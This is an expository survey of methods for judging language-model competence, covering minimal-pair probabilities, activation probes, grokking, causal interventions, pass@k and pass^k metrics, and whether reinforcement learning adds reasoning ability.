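Their example uses the eight strings that combine "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical. "The moon emerges" is about a single, known moon, "A moon emerges" is about some moon, and "The moons emerge" is about several. People on Earth write about a single, known moon far more often than about several. The table gives invented figures for a million such strings, assuming that the three messages have probabilities of 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%, that ε is 1% and that K is 3.

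| String | Grammatical? | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | yes | 941,000 |
| A moon emerges | yes | 52,000 |
| The moon emerge | no | 3,100 |
| The moons emerges | no | 3,100 |
| The moons emerge | yes | 1,000 |
| A moon emerge | no | 170 |
| A moons emerges | no | 170 |
| A moons emerge | no | 4 |

A mistake in wording a common message can be more frequent than the correct wording of a rare one. For example, "The moon emerge" is three times as common as "The moons emerge", and GPT-2 also ranked it higher. A model that ranks the strings this way may still have learned the agreement rule, along with the fact that Earth has one moon. Similarly, "He went to the store herself" might be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia.

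The remedy is to compare strings that express the same message, which is harder than changing one word. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one word, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in the example. But their definition requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely mistake by someone trying to express the same message, and "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be about one moon. Even in a set of eight strings, someone has to judge what a faulty sentence was probably meant to express.

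The model leads to three predictions, which they tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two language models for each language. The English models were GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion.

The first prediction is that the probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are correlated, because both depend on how common the message is. If grammar alone determined probability, every ungrammatical sentence would have the same near-zero probability. The correlation was strong in both languages, and generally weaker for pairs whose sentences were less similar in meaning.

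The second is that a larger difference in log probability within a pair should go with a larger difference in how acceptable people find the sentences. It did in both languages. The correlation should also weaken when the sentences in a pair are less similar in meaning, but this happened only in English. The Chinese test used just 213 pairs, and Hu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the correlation didn't weaken there, including a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

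The third prediction is that a probability threshold will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, because pooled sentences express different messages and their probabilities overlap heavily. In the experiment, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Correcting for sentence length helped only a little. When the testers compared the two sentences within each pair, the models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly.

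Mathematically, too, no threshold on raw probability can separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical one. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical strings, and infinitely many of them must be less probable than that ungrammatical string.

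Failing the threshold test therefore does not show whether a model has learned grammar, because a model that had learned none would also fail. The evidence for grammar has to come from the matched pairs. The model ranked 20% of these wrongly, and someone defending the claim that it has learned grammar could blame every error on a pair whose meanings were badly matched. That would make the claim impossible to test. Hu and colleagues measured similarity in meaning separately, which is the right protection against this if the measure is good.

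They are puzzled that the probabilities of good and bad sentences overlap so much when language models almost always write grammatical sentences. The moon example may explain why. More than 99% of the strings in the table are grammatical, so someone who sampled from this distribution would rarely see a mistake. The overlap appears only when one compares string types and gives a rare type as much weight as a common one, as a threshold test does.

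### Cold water and cold laptops

Leivada and Günther, who co-wrote the original study, continued the argument with several colleagues in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier tests had compared grammatical sentences only with ungrammatical ones. Leivada and colleagues object that such a test cannot show what is special about grammar, because a model may also assign a sentence low probability for other reasons. If the test sentences differ only in grammaticality, probability can match grammaticality perfectly and still be a poor way to detect it.

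They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. They then measured how much surprisal rose in eight openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. If surprisal were a good guide to grammar, the ungrammatical ending should have stood out.

| Ending | What is unusual about it | Predicted rise in surprisal | Result |
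|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | Less frequent, but normal | Smallest | Smallest |
| cold tears | Possible, but a strange thing to want | Second smallest | Similar to "water cold" in seven models, larger in one |
| cold laptops | Nobody can drink a laptop | Second largest | Largest in all eight |
| water cold | Ungrammatical word order | Largest | Well above "cold beer", but below "cold laptops" |

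Leivada and colleagues conclude that probabilities are too blunt to reveal a model's knowledge of syntax. They grant that the models separated normal sentences from faulty ones quite well, but they think this shows only that the faulty sentences resembled the training text less, not that the models had learned the rules.

They state two limits. First, the models had also trained on text in other languages, which may have made "water cold" less surprising, since the adjective normally follows the noun in Spanish and many other languages. Second, the study used only one type of error for each category, so a different grammatical error might have given another result.

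Even without these limits, the finding fits the model of messages and errors. "Water cold" expresses a common message with one mistake, while "cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that hardly anyone has ever had. The model allows the second to have higher surprisal. So the experiment refutes the idea that a jump in surprisal by itself reveals bad grammar, but not the claim about pairs with the same message, because "cold water" and "cold laptops" have different messages.

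The salt objection still partly holds, because the tester must know in advance that the two sentences in a pair differ only in grammar. The person who built the pair has already identified the ungrammatical sentence, and the test checks whether the model gives it the lower probability. The model does not identify the ungrammatical sentence in the way a speaker does.

Hao adds that many pairs are too easy. Hardly any learner would prefer "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" to the correct question, because nothing like it occurs in ordinary text. A pair such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is more informative, because a learner that relied only on nearby words would get it wrong.

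### Is the string distribution a competence?

Measuring string probabilities, as Hu and Levy propose, avoids both sampling noise and the demands of answering a question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". Its knowledge of sentence structure could match another model's, but asking it which sentences are grammatical would not reveal this.

A model's distribution is not an ideal competence in Chomsky's sense, though, because it mixes grammar with plausibility and word frequency. The ideal speaker's grammar treats "The moons emerge" as fully correct however rarely anyone needs to write it, but the model gives it a low probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. This isn't a defect, because a language model has to predict real text and cope with users who make mistakes. But a tester has to separate grammar from the other factors, and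 one way is to use a well-matched minimal pair. Whether the network itself separates them is a question about its activations, which the next section discusses.

The proposal's distinction is also odd, because an answer to a prompt comes from next-word probabilities too. Measuring the probability of a sentence with nothing before it is usually a fairer test of grammar than asking the model about that sentence, but the Chinese trial suggests that it can be less fair. It seems better to treat string probability as a measurement that places few additional demands on the model, and to keep "competence", as before, for whatever explains the right answers in many contexts.

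Comparing probabilities also suits some abilities better than others. Grammar can be tested with pairs of short strings that differ only in whether they are grammatical, but a working program has countless correct versions and no single counterpart that differs from it only in correctness. Hu and Levy accept that prompts are useful for open-ended tasks and for questions that are hard to turn into probability comparisons.

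Testers can use string probabilities only if they have access to them. In 2023, two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted at a conference, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probability of a token of their choice from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Hu and Levy had already had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Both 2025 studies used models with openly available weights.

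Sampling is a poor substitute for reading the probabilities directly. If one text in 200,000 began with "Every child", then, based on the figures in the first example, "Every child have studied" would appear about once in 200 billion samples. A tester who could make the model continue "Every child" would need only a few thousand samples to estimate how often "have" comes next, but a chatbot will usually reply to such a fragment instead of continuing it. Without the probabilities, an outside researcher who gets a wrong answer from a commercial chatbot has no direct way to check whether it ranks the two sentences correctly.

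## Evidence for competence from inside the network

String probabilities reflect plausibility and word frequency as well as grammar, and answering a prompt can require abilities other than the one being tested. A researcher who has a model's weights can try to avoid both problems by recording the activations its layers compute before the output. If the activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, or true answers from false ones, better than the outputs do, the model may have a competence that its outputs don't fully show. Several groups report such cases, but critics doubt that the information in the activations always affects what the model does.

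### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To build one for grammaticality, they follow four steps:

1. Collect sentences with labels that say whether each one is grammatical.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations of one layer, usually at the last text token, because only that position comes after the whole sentence.
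3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the model's weights as they are.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that were not in its training set.

A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers keep the classifier this simple because the words of a sentence determine whether it is grammatical, so a powerful classifier could learn the grammar on its own from activations that only copied the words. If a simple classifier succeeds, the network has probably computed most of what is needed to tell whether a sentence is grammatical.

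### Three measurements of the same grammar

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) combined probes with minimal pairs. It tested the base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and used three methods to measure each model's grasp of the same sentences.

| Measurement | What happens to "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter" |
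|---|---|
| Meta | A prompt asks which sentence is better English, and the researchers compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| Direct | The researchers compare the two string probabilities |
| Neuro | A probe classifies each sentence from the activations at its last text token |

Neuro gave the highest scores and Meta the lowest. On syntax, they averaged 97% and 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. He and colleagues also used pairs that differ in meaning, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks". The models did worse on these by all three measurements, and the probes reached their best scores on activations from later layers.

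Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow requests, significantly raised the Meta scores on grammar but hardly changed the Neuro scores. He and colleagues conclude that it improves performance but leaves competence largely unchanged. This fits the view that prompts make additional demands, since a tuned model has practised answering questions but has probably not learned much new grammar.

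The gap of 41 points is harder to interpret because the probe was trained on many labelled examples of the contrast, while the prompt contained none. The metrics also differ, since Meta and Direct are scored by accuracy and Neuro is scored by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

He and colleagues suggest that the probe could serve as a ground truth for competence, and that string probabilities fall short of it because the last layer specialises in predicting the next word. But in this comparison the probe's scores also came from the last layer, so that layer still contained the information. The difference must come from something after that layer or from the probe's extra training.

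### One direction for grammaticality

A probe that detects ungrammatical sentences might really be detecting improbable or implausible ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, designed a series of experiments to rule this out. They used an even simpler classifier, the mass-mean probe. It takes the average activations of the grammatical sentences and subtracts the average activations of the ungrammatical ones. The result is a list of numbers θ, which represents a direction, and the probe calls a new sentence with activations x grammatical if

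θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … > 0

Suppose a network had only two activations, with averages of (0.3, 0.1) for grammatical sentences and (−0.3, −0.1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (0.6, 0.2). A new sentence with activations (0.2, −0.1) has a score of 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

Li and Kim examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. They fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of minimal pairs, each covering a different contrast. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it clearly beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. It succeeded on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest, Qwen3-14B.

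| What the probe might be detecting | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference between the sentences | Use activations from just before the error | No signal |
| One construction only | Fit to one construction, test on others | Success rate about 2 points lower |
| Probable strings | Fit to improbable grammatical and probable ungrammatical sentences | Accuracy at most 3.2 points lower |
| Plausible sentences | Fit to plausible sentences, test on implausible ones | Accuracy about 1 point lower on average |
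| General acceptability | Remove from θ what it shares with probes for plausibility, truth and similar properties | Almost no change |

The control for probable strings matters most for the dispute in the previous section. A probe that tracked only string probability would, after training on this fitting set, have classified the ungrammatical test sentences as grammatical. The direction also partly reflects general acceptability, since probes for grammar succeeded on about 11% of the tests for properties such as plausibility, compared with 56% of the tests for grammar.

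Li and Kim also took probes fitted to English in five of the strongest models and tested them on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Chinese. In the Llama models, the probes worked almost as well on these languages as on English, but in two of the other models they worked much worse. Only some networks therefore seem to represent grammaticality in much the same way across languages.

These results are good evidence that networks separate grammar from probability internally, but they do not show that probes detect grammaticality better than string probabilities do. When Li and Kim used the probe to compare the two sentences of each pair, it did up to 13 points worse than string probability in the small models and up to 7 points better in the large ones. String probability did better overall. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that the probe did better, but their probe was trained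 more fully. Li and Kim deliberately kept theirs basic and did not search for the best layer.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge of facts. Since a single answer depends on the decoding method and the wording of the question, they defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring answers, the degree of knowledge K is

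K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

A model knows a fact perfectly if K equals 1. The score can be external (using only the model's output probabilities) or internal (able to use its activations). A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The table shows the paper's example, the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", with scores from the model Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. One external score is the probability the model assigns to the answer string. Another is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted with the question and answer together. The internal score comes from a probe.

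| Answer | Correct? | String probability | Probability of "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

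The probe ranks all the pairs correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. It would have rejected all six answers if it had been used to assess each one separately.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They left out capital cities because a model would have only about 200 possibilities to guess from. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, added the greedy answer, and had another language model mark them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one.

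The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to the difference between ranking 50% and 70% of the pairs correctly. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than using the answer's string probability in every case, so prompting could recover some of what the models failed to produce.

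For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the answer's string probability to be below 1%.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People can often recognise a name that they cannot recall, and most of us would say that they know it in one sense but not in another. The same goes for a model that can recognise the maker of the B58 but cannot name it. A user who asks who makes the B58 needs the model to name the maker.

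The size of the gap also depends on which external scores the researchers compared with the probe. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tried only three: the string probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's verdict on each answer. Only the probe was trained on labelled answers, so an external score trained the same way might have narrowed the gap.

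### A verdict lost at the last step

A later experiment shows that the difference between a model's hidden knowledge and its ordinary output can be small. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time.

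However, for a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe on the model's activations scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. But Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logits, which require no probe, and found that the model's lead for "YES" over "NO" was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs. The model preferred "YES" so strongly that it gave that answer even when the lead was smallest.

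Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by changing a single number, the threshold at which a lead counts as "YES". They chose the new threshold using other logical structures. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy nearly as much. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked the conclusions less than one point better than the logits did.

This explanation could account for part of the low Meta score in He and colleagues' experiment, since a model that prefers the answer "1" will get many pairs wrong whatever it has learned about grammar. It does not account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who compared the order of answers to the same question. Adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged.

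A finding by Villuri and colleagues bears more directly on factual questions. When a model writes its own answers, a classifier that sees only ten surface features of the answer can match or beat a probe. They did not use the questions from *Inside-Out*, but the probe there might also have relied on surface features. Its wrong training answers came from sampling at temperature 2, which makes unusual strings more likely, so it could have learned partly to prefer answers that look normal. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also reports work by Seo and colleagues, who traced much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions. Unlike patterns in the answers, those patterns cannot help a probe rank several answers to the same question.

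### A general method behind memorised answers

Researchers have stronger evidence when they know how a network computes its answers. The best-known case is the small modular-addition network mentioned earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 + 71 = 126 is one full turn plus 13 hours, so the answer is 13.

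There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as a network that had memorised its answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late, sudden improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method of the finished network from its weights and activations:

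1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. At frequency k, each step of 1 moves the position by k/113 of a turn.
2. It combines the two positions with the rules of trigonometry, which gives the position of the sum.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

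One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer clearly from wrong ones. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one turn, so for 55 + 71 the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998 and the correct answer 13 would score 1. With all five frequencies equally weighted, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4.

They confirmed the account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies made it no more accurate than guessing, while removing the other 95% of the frequencies slightly improved its results. They then kept only the five frequencies in versions of the network from earlier in training. The errors of these altered versions shrank steadily before the full network's accuracy on new sums jumped. The general method had therefore been forming before the jump, although *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that noise from the memorised answers "heavily hampered"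 it. The jump came when weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

Anyone who tested the network just before the jump would have concluded that it could not add. This is a clear case of a competence that outputs do not show, with two qualifications. First, the method grew gradually, so the network did not become competent at any one moment. Second, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep only because they had already studied the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Such measures are little help to someone who has to decide today whether a model has a hidden ability.

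Later research explained grokking as a competition between memorising and a general method, which eventually replaces memorising because it is more efficient under weight decay. The survey reports that this theory correctly predicted two further effects, ungrokking and semi-grokking, and that researchers have also found grokking outside such mathematical tasks.

### Information that nobody uses

Removing the five frequencies from the finished network destroyed the ability, so the network must have been using them. A probe alone can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a network stores whether the subject is plural but chooses each verb to match the nearest noun. A probe could read the subject's number perfectly, yet the network would still continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Its activations would contain the information needed for correct agreement,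 but the network would not be competent at agreement.

One remedy is a control that shows how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers give the items arbitrary labels and train the same probe on them. A probe that does well on these tasks can memorise labels, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the network. Li and Kim's shuffled labels serve a similar purpose.

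A control can rule out only the shortcuts it tests for. He and colleagues replaced the activations of each sentence with a random list of numbers, always the same list for the same sentence, and lowered the probe's score if it still did better than chance. This penalises a probe for recognising repeated sentences, but not for relying on a surface feature shared by different sentences, because the random lists contain none of the sentences' features. Villuri and colleagues tested for one such feature with a classifier that sees only the words that the premises and the conclusion have in common. It ranked 76% of the pairs correctly, compared with 96% for the probe.

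Even a perfect control shows only that the information is in the network. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) turned this into a measure of competence in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They define a model as competent at a task to the extent that its answers depend on the properties that determine the correct answer and on nothing else. For instance, the choice between "crosses" and "cross" should depend on whether the subject is singular, and a phrase inserted after the subject should make no difference.

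They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that fill in missing words, on 14 relations between words. In one task, the model had to complete "A laser is a … which creates coherent light" with "device", because a laser is a kind of device. The researchers trained a probe to detect this relation in the last layer, then changed each activation by at most 0.1, in the direction that most affected the probe's output, and let the network finish its computation. A competent model should change its answer after this edit, but keep it if the researchers instead alter its representation of one of the 13 other relations, such as being part of something.

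BERT and RoBERTa had almost the same average accuracy, at 0.3099 and 0.3094, but their competence scores differed more, at 0.381 for BERT and 0.334 for RoBERTa. BERT's competence score was higher on 12 of the 14 tasks. Davies and colleagues think the modest competence scores may explain why small changes in wording disrupt both models, since each relied partly on relations irrelevant to the task.

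A high score is convincing, however, only if the relevant intervention had a real effect. Changing the answer is right in only one of the 14 cases, so a model that changed its answer after every intervention would score 1/14, or about 0.07. A model that ignored every intervention would seem to score 13/14, although it used none of the relations.

Interventions can also mislead by damaging properties they were not meant to affect, which is why Davies and colleagues kept theirs small. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from BERT's early layers, later layers often recovered it, so an unchanged output does not prove that the network made no use of the information.

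The studies of grammar and factual knowledge have not yet passed this kind of test. Li and Kim leave the causal links between the grammatical direction and the rest of the network to future work. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. But it was the researchers who used the information, so the improvement came from the model and the probe together, and the answers the model gave on its own did not change.

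### Rules of thumb and algorithms

Even if an intervention shows that a network uses the right information, some critics would deny that it is competent if it relies on a collection of rules of thumb instead of a proper algorithm. Their concern is reasonable, because some copies of BERT used a word-matching rule that worked on ordinary test items and failed on others. But the line between rules of thumb and an algorithm is less clear than these critics assume.

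A network could add 226 and 68 with two rules. One uses the last digits, 6 and 8, to work out that the answer ends in 4. The other estimates that the answer lies between 288 and 297. Neither rule gives the sum alone, but together they give 294, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 4. If the estimate is always accurate enough, the two rules give the right answer to every sum and amount to an algorithm. If it gets worse for long numbers, they are a shortcut that works only for shorter ones. Two networks could use the same two rules and differ only in how long the numbers can get before the estimate becomes too inaccurate.

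Real networks fall in between. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers split the addition of long numbers into separate streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions. It also cites Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that some networks trained on modular addition used a method called the Clock, which resembles how people read a clock face. Others used a method called the Pizza, which is unfamiliar to people, though researchers can explain it.

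Millière and Rathkopf object to "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's method because it differs from ours. Modular addition supports their objection. The network adds using sines and cosines, which no child learns to do, but it correctly answers thousands of sums that were not in its training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes what happens during training as a change from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That wording is stronger than the experiment requires, but it would be strange to say that the network cannot add modulo 113 because its method is unusual.

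A better argument for critics than insisting on human methods is that we learn less from a short test of an unfamiliar mechanism than from the same test of a person. We know from experience how human abilities generalise. For example, a child who can add three-digit numbers can usually add four-digit numbers too. But nobody knows in advance where an unfamiliar mechanism will fail. This is a reason to test a model more widely, or to study its mechanism, before crediting it with a general ability, but not a reason to deny the ability once the evidence supports it.

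How general a method has to be depends on the ability. The frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn, so they would not work on a clock with 114 hours. Researchers can say with confidence that the network is competent at one kind of addition, over a fixed set of 12,769 sums, because they know its method and its limits, but they know neither for most abilities of large language models.

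## Describing a model by its sampled outputs

Researchers seldom know the method behind a large model's answers, so they judge most of its abilities by how often it succeeds. On one view, a capability is just a pattern of success across samples. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) come close to this view in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, where they define a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour under structured conditions. They look for this pattern in groups of test questions that share features such as the type of task and the required form of answer.

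The word "samples" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it for test questions, but it can also mean repeated answers to one question, such as ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" A model may succeed on most questions, on most attempts at one question, or with most wordings of that question, and none of these guarantees the others.

### Four ways to count successes

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Testers commonly use four summaries:

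- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is p.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ.
- Majority vote takes the most common final answer among k attempts and marks only that answer.

The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

Testers do not know p, so they make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what would happen if they picked k of those attempts at random:

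pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in three attempts out of ten. The ten attempts form 45 pairs. Both attempts fail in 21 of these pairs, and both succeed in 3. The estimates are therefore 24/45 (0.53) for pass@2 and 3/45 (0.07) for pass^2. Both formulas are unbiased, which means that their estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Putting 3/10 into the simpler formulas gives 0.51 and 0.09. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

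*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a condition that matters for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The formulas assume that no attempt changes the outside world for later ones. If an agent deletes a file on its first attempt, the tester has to restore it before the second.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a reasonable guide when a programmer can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. It is less suitable for customer service, because a customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by the agent's success in other attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

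### Two models with the same score

On a hypothetical ten-question test, Model A has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Model B always answers the same five questions correctly and always gets the other five wrong. The table also includes a guesser with a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering each question correctly.

| | Model A | Model B | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
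| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| pass@1000 | practically 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| pass^10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | practically 0 |

A and B have the same ordinary score. With ten attempts per question, A's score is nearly perfect on pass@k and close to zero on pass^k, while B's score stays the same on both. With 1,000 attempts, the guesser overtakes B on pass@k, even though it has no information about the answers. Like UNIFORM, the random machine described earlier, the guesser shows that any system that gives the right answer some probability will score well on pass@k if k is high enough.

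Under majority vote, A's result also depends on how often its wrong answers agree. If they are all different, the correct answer nearly always wins, but if A makes the same mistake every time it fails, the correct answer wins about half the time.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, used this pair of models to argue for a measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model answers correctly with probability at least τ. Cover@τ for A is 100% at every threshold up to 0.5 and zero above that, while for B it is 50% at every threshold above zero. They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The weights are equal at k = 1, but at k = 10 thresholds below 0.2 have 89% of the weight, so pass@k becomes less informative about reliability as k grows.

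Real models fall between A and B. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row. So it must have succeeded more reliably on some tasks than on others, as B does.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models are also inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analyses. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 26 at least once in three attempts (a pass@3 of 0.542) and 15 all three times (a pass^3 of 0.312), so its results varied between attempts on 11 tasks. In another group of 18 tasks, it failed every time. With only one attempt per task, a tester could not have told the consistent failures from the occasional ones.

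### When one success in many is useful

Repeated sampling was already a way to get better results from a weak model before reasoning models became common. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

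The same method was much less useful for mathematical word problems, which usually lack the kind of tests that can pick out a correct program. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem, either by majority vote, which misses correct answers that are rare, or with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

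Even rare successes can come from valid reasoning rather than chance. Brown and colleagues read 105 written solutions that had reached the right answer to school-level problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. But some models still fail after many attempts. The Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Large-k sampling can therefore distinguish between models if correct answers are hard to guess.

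### Does reinforcement learning add capabilities?

The choice between these measures led to a dispute about how reasoning models learn. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The dispute is about whether this training gives the model new capabilities or makes existing ones reliable.

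Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original (base) models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

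Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, and after training it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 60%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model is practically certain to solve all ten, while the trained model still solves six.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training did not produce new reasoning. The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, although this check used only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k.

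Pure guessing is an unlikely explanation for the base model's results, though the checks on this cover few problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

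In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursued the objection with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, named for the chain of thought, or working, that a model writes before its answer. An attempt counts as a success only if the answer is correct and another language model approves the working. By this measure, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The advantage was less clear on easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

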